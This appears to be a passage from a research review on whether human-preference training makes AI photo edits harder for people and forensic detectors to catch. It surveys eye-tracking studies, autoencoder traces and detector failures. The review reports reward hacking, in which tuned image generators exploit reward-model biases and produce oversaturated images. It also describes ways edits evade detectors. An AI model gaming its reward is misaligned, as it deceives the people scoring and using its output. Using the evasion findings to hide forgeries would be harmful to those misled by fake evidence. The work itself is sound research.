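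Participants looked longer at larger edits, spending about 16% of their viewing time on small edits and 60% on large ones. This is partly because a region that fills a third of a picture is hard to avoid. Relative to their area, small edits drew more attention than large ones.

The plausibility of an edit had no measurable effect on where people looked, but the odds of a correct judgment were about twice as high for implausible edits as for plausible ones. The size of the edit had a much weaker effect on judgments, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

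Attention researchers call the second failure "looked but failed to see". In an experiment that Deng cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla, although many had looked directly at it. Deng's participants looked at the altered region in 1,381 of 1,704 viewings of edited pictures, but judged only 841 of these viewings correctly. At least 540 of the 863 wrong answers therefore came from people who had looked at the edit.

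These figures are approximate. The study used participants' own webcams, which track eyes less precisely than laboratory equipment, and 12% of the recorded gaze points fell outside the picture. The sample was also small. The main statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not for some photographs being harder than others, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. The two main effects, of size on looking and of plausibility on judgment, were strong enough that they would probably still appear in a stricter analysis, though their estimated sizes might change.

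The 2017 experiments seem to conflict with Deng's result. Plausibility had no consistent effect in them, and the amount of change to the pixels predicted detection better, with a correlation of 0.80 in the second experiment. But "implausible" means different things in the two studies. The 2017 edits broke physical rules about light and perspective, while Deng's put the wrong object in a scene. People know that a toaster does not belong where a dog would lie, but they seldom check which way a shadow falls. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments in which people caught larger errors of this kind more often, but still caught few overall. Software also has more trouble with plausible edits. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine programs that locate edits,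 and plausible edits were harder to locate in 26 of 27 comparisons.

This matters for premise 2 because whether an edit suits the scene depends mainly on the request. Somebody faking evidence against the mayor will ask for something that fits the scene, such as an envelope. Preference training can make the envelope blend in better, but Deng's participants missed about half of the edits made by a model that simply fills a marked region.

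### Newer editors and the missing comparison

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a quiz the researchers ran at Microsoft, in which 12,500 players judged real and AI images in August 2024. Players identified 63% of AI images overall, but they identified as AI fewer than half of the real photographs in which a model had replaced one object with a generated version. The researchers warn that they did not choose the images to allow a fair comparison between methods.

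Roca and colleagues also suspect that people have learned to associate the studio polish of preference-trained generators with AI, which might make their pictures easier to recognize. The three images that fooled players most were all real photographs with unusual light or color. Players correctly identified one of these, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, only 12.6% of the time. The researchers did not test their explanation.

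A lower figure often comes up in discussions of AI images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 people were right only 54% of the time when they sorted real photographs from portraits made with Midjourney v7. That figure can't be used as a detection rate for edits, because the task was different. Midjourney had generated each fake portrait entirely, and Pavão had picked the most convincing of several attempts. Viewers could judge any part of the picture, because all of it was either real or generated. In an edited photograph, most of the picture comes from a real scene, and viewers have to find the part that doesn't.

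*CannyEdit* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name, provides the strongest evidence that an AI edit can pass unnoticed. The study showed 137 people pairs of images, one real and one edited, and asked which was edited, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. General users picked CannyEdit's image 49% of the time, and 41 people with formal training or experience in AI-generated images picked it 42% of the time. Participants identified edits from competing methods in 76% to 89% of pairs. The method's developers ran the study, so they had an interest in the result, and they used only edits that had followed the instruction well. However, they had excluded participants who were bad at spotting AI edits, which should have made it harder for edits to pass unnoticed.

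CannyEdit steers an existing model without further training, so nobody trained it on people's choices between edits. Its edits still became nearly invisible, which weakens the "therefore" in premise 2.

Newer editors do not always do so well. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from the object in each of 452 photographs. They used Google's Nano Banana 2 for 64% of the pictures and a manual eraser for the rest. Three annotators saw the edited pictures and the originals, shuffled and unlabelled, and rated visible signs of editing from 1 to 5. The edited pictures averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4.

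This was a quality check rather than a detection experiment, and the average covers both the AI editor and the eraser. The annotators were also answering a question about the missing part, so they knew where to look, and a bicycle without a handlebar looks suspicious however well the image is edited. Still, the ratings suggest that a widely used 2026 editor, or the eraser, often leaves signs that an attentive person can see.

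The same benchmark gives a reason to doubt AI judges. In 98% of their answers on edited pictures, the annotators correctly said that the part was not visible. The rate was this high partly because the researchers redid edits that had confused them. Nine AI models released in 2026 gave that answer only 40% to 70% of the time. If a model that scores edits during training can overlook a missing handlebar, it may also overlook flaws that people would notice.

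None of these researchers tested premise 2 directly. A direct test would give the same requests to two versions of one AI editor, from before and after preference optimization, and have people judge the results without knowing which pictures were genuine. The existing experiments show that people miss many edits, but not that training on human preferences is the reason.

### Training and expertise

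In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws that image generators leave, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. The analysts' accuracy at telling real photographs from AI-generated images rose from 72% to about 82%. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 percentage points, but the improvement on AI-generated images was too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier training, mostly with portraits, had tended to help people catch more fakes but also made them distrust more genuine pictures. Training that reduces false alarms is valuable because it helps genuine photographs remain credible as evidence.

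The lesson might help less with spotting edits, because the test images were wholly generated and an inpainted photograph may contain no hands or text that a model drew. Reward models also now penalize several of the flaws the lesson covers, so its advice may soon be out of date.

Experience alone seems to help only a little. Before the lesson, analysts who had never done forensic work scored 63%, while those with less than a year's experience and those with more both scored about 74%. Each group had only about ten people. In the 2017 experiments, an interest in photography made little or no difference.

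### Readers who are not looking for edits

Participants in nearly all of these experiments knew that some of the pictures were fake. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) notes that studies in the field typically use fixed sets of images and explicitly ask participants to evaluate them. Someone reading the news gets no such prompt and rarely looks at one picture for half a minute, which is how long the typical participant spent in the first 2017 experiment.

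Two studies tested whether people notice other kinds of manipulation. In a 2023 experiment on video, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who received no warning were no more likely to notice something odd when they watched a deepfake than when they watched genuine video. Other participants were told that at least one of five videos of Tom Cruise was fake, and 78% of them still failed to single it out. In a 2026 study of police lineups, *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, researchers altered faces in Photoshop and later asked participants whether they had noticed anything about them. Only 19% mentioned editing.

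Ordinary readers usually aren't looking for fakes, so they probably catch fewer edits than the 56% to 65% typical of the single-image experiments. They probably also mistake fewer genuine photographs for fakes. But they can use information that the experimenters left out, including the caption, the account that posted the picture and the replies. For example, a reader who misses the envelope added to the mayor's photograph may still see a reply that links to the original.

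## Whether training for human approval removes hidden traces

Premise 3 is that forensic detectors do not make up for what people miss. Most detectors look for hidden traces, which are statistical patterns in the pixels that people do not normally see. A reward based on how an edit looks does not directly depend on these patterns, so preference optimization could remove every smear and misplaced shadow but leave the hidden traces unchanged. It could also change them by accident, because training that alters how pictures look also alters their pixel statistics. This could make edits easier or harder for software to detect.

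### The trace an autoencoder leaves

Most current editors are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses the photograph into a much smaller array of numbers, a denoising network edits that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, compresses the 786,432 color values of a 512 × 512 photograph into 16,384 numbers, so its autoencoder has to discard some information.

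Much of what compression discards is sensor noise, the fine grain that a camera adds to every picture. Nebioglu and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which a photograph is a scene plus random noise, and the compressed version records only the scene. If training penalizes the squared difference between the decoded picture and the original, the decoder's best output is the average of all the photographs that would compress to the same numbers. Those photographs share a scene but differ in their noise, so averaging keeps the scene and cancels the noise. If a sensor recorded neighboring brightness values of 98, 103, 99 and 100 on a plain wall, the decoder would return four values close to 100. The decoder does this across the whole picture, including parts nobody asked to change, so the missing grain is a whole-image trace.

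Real autoencoders train on several penalties at once and may keep some of the noise, so the proof does not guarantee how they behave. Nebioglu and colleagues tested it by measuring how much fine and coarse detail the unedited background had after each stage of inpainting. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3% of the change, and the denoising network, which does the editing, added 1.6%.

They then ran a forensic detector on versions of the pictures that isolated each possible cause. It flagged 1% of untouched photographs, but 91% of unedited photographs that had only gone through the autoencoder. It flagged 89% of ordinary inpainted pictures, and still flagged 88% when the researchers restored the original content of the edited region but kept the decoded background. A flag from this detector therefore means that a picture passed through a certain kind of software, whether or not anyone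 changed what it shows. If a newspaper used a latent diffusion tool only to sharpen a genuine photograph, the detector could flag it just as it would a forgery.

Not every editor leaves this trace. RePaint, an inpainting method that works directly on pixels, preserves the original background, and the detector flagged only 10% of its pictures. Nebioglu and colleagues name closed commercial editors as the main gap in their evidence. Those that regenerate the whole picture may well leave a strong trace, but the same test is impossible because the edited region isn't disclosed.

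### Why preference training may leave the trace alone

The trace can be very specific to one decoder. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests for it by passing a picture through an autoencoder. A picture that came from the same autoencoder's decoder hardly changes, while a camera photograph changes more. The test used images that four versions of Stable Diffusion had generated from scratch, with a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine photographs. It caught 94% to 100% of the images when it used the generator's own decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a near-identical version. The official release of Stable Diffusion XL contains two versions of its autoencoder with slightly different weights. In the main comparison, the test caught 7% of the model's images with one version and all of them with the other.

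Preference optimization usually tunes the model's denoising network, as both DPO and GRPO do, and neither method requires any change to the decoder. If a developer keeps the same decoder, the trace it leaves should survive tuning, however much better the edits look. This conclusion follows from how the training works and still needs to be measured directly.

Pandey's result also means that a minor decoder update could hide images from a detector built around the old version, even without preference training. Ordinary handling also weakens the trace. The share of generated images that Pandey's trained detectors caught fell by 19 to 27 percentage points when the images were resized and saved again as JPEGs, or slightly blurred.

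### The best any detector could do

A mathematical limit helps to separate what people see from what software can find. It uses the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how different two collections of images are. For any property that a detector might check, one can compare the share of edited images that have it with the share of genuine images that have it. TV is the largest such gap over all possible properties. It is 0 if the two collections are statistically identical and 1 if some property separates them perfectly. When half of the images are edited, the best possible detector has

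accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Suppose that unusually faint grain distinguishes edited images from genuine ones better than any other property, and that 50% of edited images have it but only 10% of genuine ones do. TV is then 0.4, and no detector can be right more than 70% of the time. A detector that flags faint grain reaches this limit, because it correctly classifies 50% of the edited images and 90% of the genuine ones.

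The formula also gives a minimum TV for any accuracy achieved. People in Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment were right 67.7% of the time, averaged over real photographs and complete inpainted outputs, so the differences they could see amount to a TV of at least 0.35. The detector that flagged 89% of inpainted pictures and 1% of untouched photographs was right 94% of the time, which requires a TV of at least 0.88.

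An editor that satisfied every viewer would reduce people's accuracy to 50%. It could do so without lowering the detector's accuracy, because TV includes every difference in the pixels and viewers respond to only some of them. Training would lower TV only by making the editor's pixels more like a camera's, and human approval rewards that only where viewers can see the difference.

The limit describes an ideal detector that knows exactly how the two collections differ. Existing detectors can perform far worse, especially with an unfamiliar editor. Training could therefore also make edits harder to detect in practice even if TV stays high.

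### What reward models favor

There is also reason to expect preference training to increase TV. People choosing between two pictures do not always prefer the one that looks more like an ordinary photograph, and reward models learn from those choices. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, a project on photorealistic image generation, point out that a candid snapshot may look completely real and still score poorly because it is not attractive. They add that HPSv2, an earlier version of the HPSv3 reward model, favors red tones and PickScore, another widely used reward model, favors purple.

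The most relevant evidence on editing comes from *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to tune two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. FLUX.1 Fill also made the edits in Deng's eye-tracking study. For each request, the model being tuned produced 16 candidates, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. This was done with each of nine reward models. HPSv2 gave higher scores to images with bright light, crowded detail and vivid colors, while PickScore tended to do the opposite. Combining the rankings of all nine reduced these biases.

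Longer training can exaggerate a bias until it is obvious. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an image generator against an HPS reward model, and its pictures became oversaturated and unrealistic. They also tested whether reward models penalize visible mistakes, using 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with a flaw such as a distorted tennis racket or an extra limb. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of pairs, and a popular aesthetic score did so in 42%. Training an editor on such a reward puts little pressure on it to remove even visible flaws.

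People sometimes notice when preference tuning makes images worse. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, had people compare Stable Diffusion 3 with a version tuned on PickScore. Participants preferred the tuned version's aesthetics but rated its image quality lower. Human choices can also bias the reward. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that participants tended to rate pictures with more attractive faces as better even when the pictures were no more faithful, and that this bias passed into reward models and the generators trained on them. A similar bias could lead an editor to slightly beautify a bystander whom the user never asked to change. Investigators might then find the difference if they had another photograph of that person.

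If a reward consistently gives higher scores to vivid color or flawless skin, the tuned model's pictures will contain more of both than genuine photographs do, and a detector can learn the difference. The effect is probably weaker in editing models than in image generators, because an editing model starts from a real photograph and many developers reward it for preserving everything the user didn't ask to change.

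### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly in text. Many language models are available both as a base model, trained only to predict the next word, and as a post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions and often to match human preferences. Detectors identify text from the post-trained versions more easily.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base and post-trained language models the same openings from human-written news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and removed nonsensical base-model text. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base-model ones. GPTZero, another commercial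 detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9% respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not show this pattern, and it was also prone to flagging human writing.

A second comparison had a similar result. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) prompted the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B with single sentences by human writers. GPTZero gave the base version's text a 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the probabilities were 30.3% and 17.1%.

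Both studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, so they cannot show which stage of post-training is responsible. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) tested the stages separately using the OLMo-3-7B family, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage. Their detector caught 97.33% of the base model's texts and 100% of the DPO-trained version's. They suggest that post-training narrows the range of a model's writing and removes some of the variation found in human prose.

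The gap in that study is under three percentage points, compared with roughly 80 to 90 for the commercial detectors that Anand and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that Basani and Chen trained their detector on text from every version, including the base model. Commercial detectors may have been trained on much more assistant text than base-model text. If so, much of the larger gap comes from which models the detectors were trained to recognize, and much less from how far each model's writing is from a human's. *PolyAlign* (2026), a study of training language models to write more like people, adds that a low detection score is neither necessary nor sufficient for natural writing.

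Text is only partly comparable to images. A reader sees every word that a text detector analyzes, so these studies concern style, and the closest equivalents in a picture are color, lighting and finish. Text has nothing like the grain that a decoder removes. A chatbot also writes its answer from scratch, while an AI image editor is constrained by the original photograph. The text studies make it plausible that training on human approval can give a model a recognizable style, but they cannot show what happens to a whole-image trace.

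### Image generators before and after tuning

RealGen contains evidence on both sides. Its developers had image generators make pictures from descriptions of 1,000 real photographs, then scored the generated pictures in several ways. Effort, a forensic detector not used to train any of the models in the table below, estimated the probability that each picture was real. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared generated pictures with real photographs and chose which looked more realistic in each pair.

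| Model | Average probability of being real, according to Effort | Share of comparisons in which GPT-5 picked the generated picture over a real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev tuned on PickScore | 12.8% | 23.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| FLUX-Krea | 18.4% | 37.6% |
| SRPO | 24.7% | 40.7% |

The first three rows come close to a controlled experiment because Ye and colleagues tuned the same generator on two rewards learned from human preferences. GPT-5 rated images from both tuned versions as more realistic in direct comparisons, but Effort rated them as less likely to be real. This would be expected if preference training improves the visible features of an image and leaves other traces unchanged or makes them stronger.

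The result is still weak evidence. Effort's score changes by only two or three points, and the table gives no margins of error. Ye and colleagues were proposing an alternative to preference rewards, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also observed that both rewards pushed pictures toward cartoonish or artistic styles and left an oily texture on faces, so Effort may have been responding to a visible style.

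The last two rows show the opposite result. Effort rated pictures from FLUX-Krea and SRPO, which their developers tuned specifically for realism, as more likely to be real than FLUX.1-dev's. Two other detectors in the benchmark gave the same result. SRPO is a tuned version of FLUX.1-dev, so the two can be compared as before and after. Its training also uses a human-preference reward, but scores each picture against paired positive and negative descriptions, which lets its developers target realism. FLUX-Krea started from a rawer base model rather than the finished FLUX.1-dev, and its training also included a large set of images that people had selected for quality, so preference training may not explain its higher score.

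In these rows, the effect seems to depend on which qualities the reward favors. A general reward for appeal moved FLUX.1-dev's pictures slightly further from photographs in Effort's scoring, and a reward aimed at realism moved them closer. The rewards used for editors fall between these two. Pico-Banana-400K and CheckDistill both reward natural lighting and clean blending, which are closer to realism than to beauty, while JoyAI-Image relies on HPSv3. Effort gave even SRPO's pictures an average probability of only about 25% of being real, so it still rated most of them as fake. All of these models generated whole pictures, so none of the rows shows what would happen to a photograph in which only an envelope is new.

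Detector scores can themselves become a training target, and a model trained that way would say little about the effects of human approval.

### Visible quality and difficulty of detection

If hidden traces disappeared along with visible flaws, better-looking pictures should generally be harder to detect. RealGen's table offers only slight support for this. Across the 13 models it lists besides its own, the rank correlation between GPT-5's comparisons with real photographs and Effort's scores is about 0.2. GPT-5 picked pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 over real photographs 34% of the time, compared with 13% for FLUX.1-dev, but Effort gave GPT-Image-1 the lowest score of all, 5.7%.

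Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *REALIS*, a collection of real photographs and pictures from 42 generators, while assembling an especially difficult test set. Restricting the set to the generators that were hardest to detect lowered the average AUC of existing detectors from 81% to 72%. Also requiring high visual quality scores from a model lowered it by less than one further point. The choice of generator therefore mattered far more than picture quality, although the quality requirement may have had little effect because the remaining generators already produced mostly good pictures.

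*MiraGe* (2025), which presents a method for detecting AI images, reports a counterexample. Its detector correctly classified 97.5%, 93.9% and 93.5% of the images from three generators, and accuracy fell as a measure called CLIP score rose. The paper interprets this as evidence that more realistic images are harder to detect. But three generators are too few to establish a trend, and CLIP score mainly measures how well a picture matches its description rather than how realistic it looks. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in one set of generators but could not reproduce it more widely. It concludes that detection depends mainly on how closely a generator's patterns resemble those in the detector's training data.

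Preference training might therefore make edits harder to detect even if it removed no traces, because the edits would differ from those the detector was trained on. Retraining the detector on the new editor's output should restore most of the lost accuracy, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on edited photographs. Removing a trace would be more serious, because retraining cannot recover information that is no longer in the file.

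### Rewarding detectability directly

Developers need not leave the matter to chance. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, trained language models to write better and to be easier to detect at the same time. For each question, the model wrote five answers. A detector scored how recognizable each one was as machine-written, and an evaluator scored its quality. The researchers put the two scores on the same scale and combined them:

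combined score = α × detectability + (1 − α) × quality

With α at 0.5, both counted equally. The answers with the highest and lowest combined scores became a preference pair for DPO.

On essay writing, the detector's AUC rose from 87.0% to 99.3%, and the average essay mark rose from 6.77 to 7.19 out of 9. The improvement in detection was larger at strict thresholds, which matter when a false accusation does serious harm. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human essays, the detector caught 84.5% of machine essays, up from 10.5%. The method also helped with more capable models. Across three tasks, the average AUC for untuned Qwen3 models was 88.7% at 4 billion parameters and 76.0% at 14 billion, and joint training raised both to about 97%.

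An image editor should have more room than a language model to please people while keeping its output detectable, because pixels can carry patterns that don't affect how a picture looks. A developer could reward the editor for making edits that a detector can recognize, as well as for following instructions, preserving the rest of the image and blending in its changes. The model would then learn to add something like a watermark, which viewers might never notice.

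The approach offers limited protection for photographic evidence. Saito and colleagues designed it for a company that wants to recognize its own model's output with its own detector. A forger can use an editor whose developer hasn't adopted it, or download an open model and retrain it. In an image, the added pattern would also have to survive the resizing and compression that weakened the trace in Pandey's tests.

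### An experiment that would settle it

The missing test of premise 2, in which people judge one editor's images from before and after preference optimization, would also answer this question if several forensic detectors scored the same images. Both versions of the editor would need to use the same random starting noise and the same decoder. If people became less accurate but the detectors did not, preference training would have hidden the edits only from people. If both became less accurate, the researchers would need to retrain the detectors on the tuned editor's output to find out whether the traces had disappeared or only changed.

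The experiment would need two further controls. Any extra training might alter hidden traces, so a third version of the editor should train for just as long on pairs whose winners were picked at random. The genuine and edited files would also have to match in size and format. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a popular test set, every real photograph was 500 pixels wide but only one of the 11,170 generated images was, so a detector could score almost perfectly by checking the width.

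RealGen's comparison of FLUX.1-dev with its two tuned versions comes closest to this design, but it tested generation. For editing, Shen and colleagues have already built most of what the experiment requires. They have versions of two inpainting models from before and after DPO, and they trained a control version of each model on random pairs. They judged the results with standard image metrics, GPT-4 and human evaluators, and running forensic detectors on the same pictures would take little extra work. Only the companies could run the experiment on closed commercial editors, because nobody else has the versions from before preference training.

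## How well forensic detectors find AI edits

Preference training may leave hidden traces of editing in place. These traces count against premise 3 only if working detectors can find them, even in pictures from unfamiliar AI editors, without also flagging many genuine photographs.

### What detectors look for

The oldest detectors search for local traces of a splice, such as a seam or a second round of compression. MVSS-Net, for example, examines edges and fine noise at several scales. Another detector, PIM, relies on how cameras record color. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the camera fills in the other two from neighboring points. This leaves regular correlations between pixels, which a splice interrupts.

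Other methods look for noise from the camera. The pixels on a sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light, and these differences leave the same pattern in every picture the camera takes. An investigator who has the camera can check whether the pattern appears in a disputed photograph. TruFor, a widely used detector, doesn't need the camera. It was trained to recognize camera noise in general, and it marks areas where the noise seems wrong. Regenerating the whole image disturbs the noise everywhere, so no area stands out.

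Detectors of generated images search for traces of the software, such as regular peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. Some, like Pandey's test, measure how closely a model reproduces the picture.

The newest detectors are multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Researchers have trained some of them, such as SIDA and FakeShield, to judge whether a picture is authentic and explain why. General-purpose models can attempt the same task without special training. A written explanation appeals to a newspaper or a court because a person can check it against the picture.

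Nearly all current detectors learn from images labeled real or fake, so they may learn any difference between the two groups, including an accidental one. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem back to at least 2013, when a researcher noticed that the forged and genuine pictures in one collection were stored at different JPEG qualities, so a detector could do well on it by measuring compression. Guillaro and colleagues also found that the same detector could rate most of one generator's pictures as fake or most of them as real, depending on which photo collection the pictures were based on.

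Guillaro and colleagues also show how a high AUC can mislead. AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a user needs one to decide which pictures to flag. One detector they trained had an AUC of 94.6% on images from the generator FLUX but was right only 51.5% of the time at its standard threshold, because it classified nearly all the pictures, real and fake, the same way.

### Existing detectors on a current editor's output

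The most direct test of premise 3 is the November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They used edits that Google's Nano-Banana had made for Pico-Banana-400K, a dataset that counted an edit as a success only if it got a high score, based partly on seamlessness. Their main test had 1,950 edits of 13 kinds, such as removing an object, changing someone's age or replacing the text on a sign, and 1,950 genuine photographs, nearly all of them the originals of those edits. The researchers gave both groups the same range of sizes and the same file format, so that detectors could not use size or format to tell them apart.

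No detector did well as released. SIDA had the highest AUC, 58.0%, followed by PIM with 57.4%. PIM flagged 94% of the edits but also 89% of the genuine photographs, while SIDA flagged 3.4% of the edits and 1.4% of the genuine photographs. MVSS-Net's AUC was 43.4%, so it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious than the edits.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained three forensic detectors on 10,000 Nano-Banana edits, each paired with its original. AUC rose to 98.7% for PIM, 99.1% for TruFor and 100% for MVSS-Net. They also trained a small 3-billion-parameter multimodal model to give a verdict and mark the edited regions, and it reached 93.1%. These detectors did almost as well on three kinds of edit that were missing from their training: changed facial expressions, moved objects and new fonts.

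These scores alone would be enough to reject premise 3. The researchers then tested whether the detectors were responding to the edits at all.

### Detecting the editor instead of the edit

For 630 of the edits, Nguyen and colleagues made a version in which the changed region showed the original scene again. The rest was still Nano-Banana's output, so the picture depicted nothing false. They also made a version in which only the changed region came from Nano-Banana. To check whether the detectors were reacting to the join between the two images, they made a control by adding a harmless patch from a reprocessed copy of the original photograph to the original. All versions went through the same resizing and compression. The table gives each retrained detector's AUC for telling each version apart from the original photograph.

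| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete edited picture | 96.4% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Edit undone, rest from the editor | 82.4% | 98.5% | 69.9% |
| Edit kept, rest from the original | 71.9% | 92.1% | 63.8% |
| Control with a harmless patch | 49.0% | 50.7% | 53.2% |

A detector that recognized edits would score near 50% on the second row, where the pictures contain no edit, and much higher on the third, where they contain the whole edit. All three detectors scored higher on the second row than on the third. They had mainly learned the trace that Nano-Banana leaves across the whole image. Their scores on the third row do not prove that they learned anything else, because the edited patch also carries Nano-Banana's trace.

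Other results support the same conclusion. The multimodal model caught 58.5% of the edits that left no visible evidence and 60.3% of the rest. For 65% of the edits it caught, it marked the entire picture as the edited region. After retraining, TruFor flagged 17% of the pixels that were far from an edit and had not visibly changed, up from 7%.

Recognizing an AI editor's trace is still useful when a photograph is supposed to be unedited, but a detector that has learned one editor's trace may miss another's.

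To test this, the researchers had Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model from Alibaba, carry out the same instructions on 390 of the photographs. On Nano-Banana's edits of these photographs, the three forensic detectors had AUCs between 93% and 100%. On Qwen's edits, TruFor's AUC fell to 41%, MVSS-Net's to 69% and PIM's to 70%. At their standard thresholds, TruFor flagged 8% of the Qwen edits, MVSS-Net 1.5% and PIM 43%. The multimodal model's score fell less, from 79% to 67%.

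Nguyen and colleagues also scored 4,893 edits by 18 other editors, including versions of GPT Image, Seedream and FLUX.2. Across all 18, the detectors trained on Nano-Banana had AUCs between 45% and 60%. The highest AUC for a single editor was MVSS-Net's 84.6% on Nano Banana Pro, a later Google editor from the same family, but MVSS-Net flagged only 18% of that editor's edits.

The trace could be Google's SynthID watermark, a signal that Nano-Banana adds to its pictures so that software can recognize them. To test this, the researchers trained new copies of TruFor and MVSS-Net on 450 Qwen edits made with code that adds no watermark. Both detectors scored 80% on other Qwen edits. On Qwen pictures with the edit undone, TruFor scored 63% and MVSS-Net 61%, well above the control. An editor can therefore leave a trace across the whole image without a watermark, although SynthID may strengthen the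 trace that Nano-Banana leaves.

### Pictures in which only the edited region is new

Nebioglu and colleagues also used their inpainted pictures with restored backgrounds to find out what 16 detection systems rely on. These pictures had the same generated content as the complete outputs, so a detector that recognized that content should have done equally well on both.

The two commercial services in the test, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, were right 91.4% and 92.6% of the time when the model had reproduced the whole picture. When the background was original, their accuracy fell to 54.8% and 55.5%, almost entirely because they missed more edits. The share of edited pictures that Hive flagged fell from 83.4% to 10.2%, and Sightengine's share fell from 86.2% to 12.0%. Their false positive rates stayed at about 1% or less. A customer might therefore never notice the failure, because the services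 would still rarely flag genuine photographs.

The researchers also tested the services on parts of pictures. Hive was right 87% of the time when given only the background of an ordinary inpainted picture, and 60% of the time when given only the generated part. It was therefore relying mostly on the background, which nobody had asked to change.

Most of the other systems failed in the same way, and those that had done best on ordinary inpainting generally lost the most. The accuracy of Guillaro and colleagues' detector fell only from 97.4% to 81.1%, because they had designed its training to avoid accidental shortcuts and had included inpainted pictures. But it was right only 56% of the time on edits that covered a fifth of the picture or less, which made up three quarters of the collection.

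Nebioglu and colleagues point out that widely used editing programs already offer to keep the original background, so a user can produce a picture with a local edit on an original background without trying to avoid detection. A newsroom that relied on these detectors would miss such edits because most of the trace the detectors rely on is absent, and it could miss fully regenerated pictures because the trace is unfamiliar.

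### Small edits and newer generators

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors trained only on wholly generated images could find inpainting. It combined three public collections, with about 337,000 inpainted images and 31,000 genuine ones. The best detector had an AUC of 86% on BR-Gen, 69% on TGIF and 52% on TGIF2, the newest of the three.

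The detectors were much worse at finding small edits. When an edit covered less than 5% of the picture, every detector performed close to chance. The best one did as well as it had on wholly generated images only when the edit covered about 65% of the picture. A forger usually needs to change much less than that. For example, an envelope added to a mayor's hand might fill 1% of a photograph.

Results also varied with the generator. The best detector had AUCs of 88% to 90% on four older inpainting models but only 41% to 45% on Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX. Pandolfini and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer models' more realistic textures. That may be part of the reason, but the older models' edits covered 56% of the picture on average, while those by Firefly and FLUX covered only 5.5%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop is due to better generators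 and how much to smaller edits.

Small edits that leave few traces are harder to detect even when the editor is familiar to the detector. Nguyen and colleagues' multimodal model caught 70% of the Nano-Banana edits that added an object but only 39% of those that removed one. An added object gives the detector some new content to examine.

Existing detectors are also weak at catching images from multimodal models, which handle text and pictures together and which chat assistants increasingly use to make images. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) had five such models and two diffusion models generate pictures from the same 2,000 descriptions. Four detectors, two of them commercial, generally caught fewer of the multimodal models' pictures. The gap was widest for one detector, which caught more than 81% of the pictures from both diffusion models but only 48%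 of those from Janus, a multimodal model.

Even a detector that Leng and colleagues had trained on all seven models became less accurate when the multimodal models received longer, more detailed descriptions. Its hit rate on one of them, TokenFlow, fell from 93% to 80%, while its results for the diffusion models barely changed. The pictures were all wholly generated, so the figures do not apply directly to edits, but they suggest that a detector's hit rate can depend on how people use a generator as well as on which one they use.

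### Verdicts with explanations

Nguyen and colleagues also trained their multimodal model to write an explanation before giving a verdict. Its AUC fell from 93% to 53%, and it classified 80% of the edited pictures as genuine. When the researchers gave it an explanation written for a different picture, its verdict matched that explanation every time.

They then tested whether the reasons the model cited mattered to its verdict. Covering the region it had pointed to reversed its verdict on 77% of the edited pictures, while covering a random region of the same shape did so on 37%, so the explanation was connected to the verdict. But the figures were similar, at 68% and 37%, for genuine photographs that the model had wrongly flagged, so it could rely on a flaw that did not exist. Merely saving an edited picture again reversed 17% of the model's correct verdicts.

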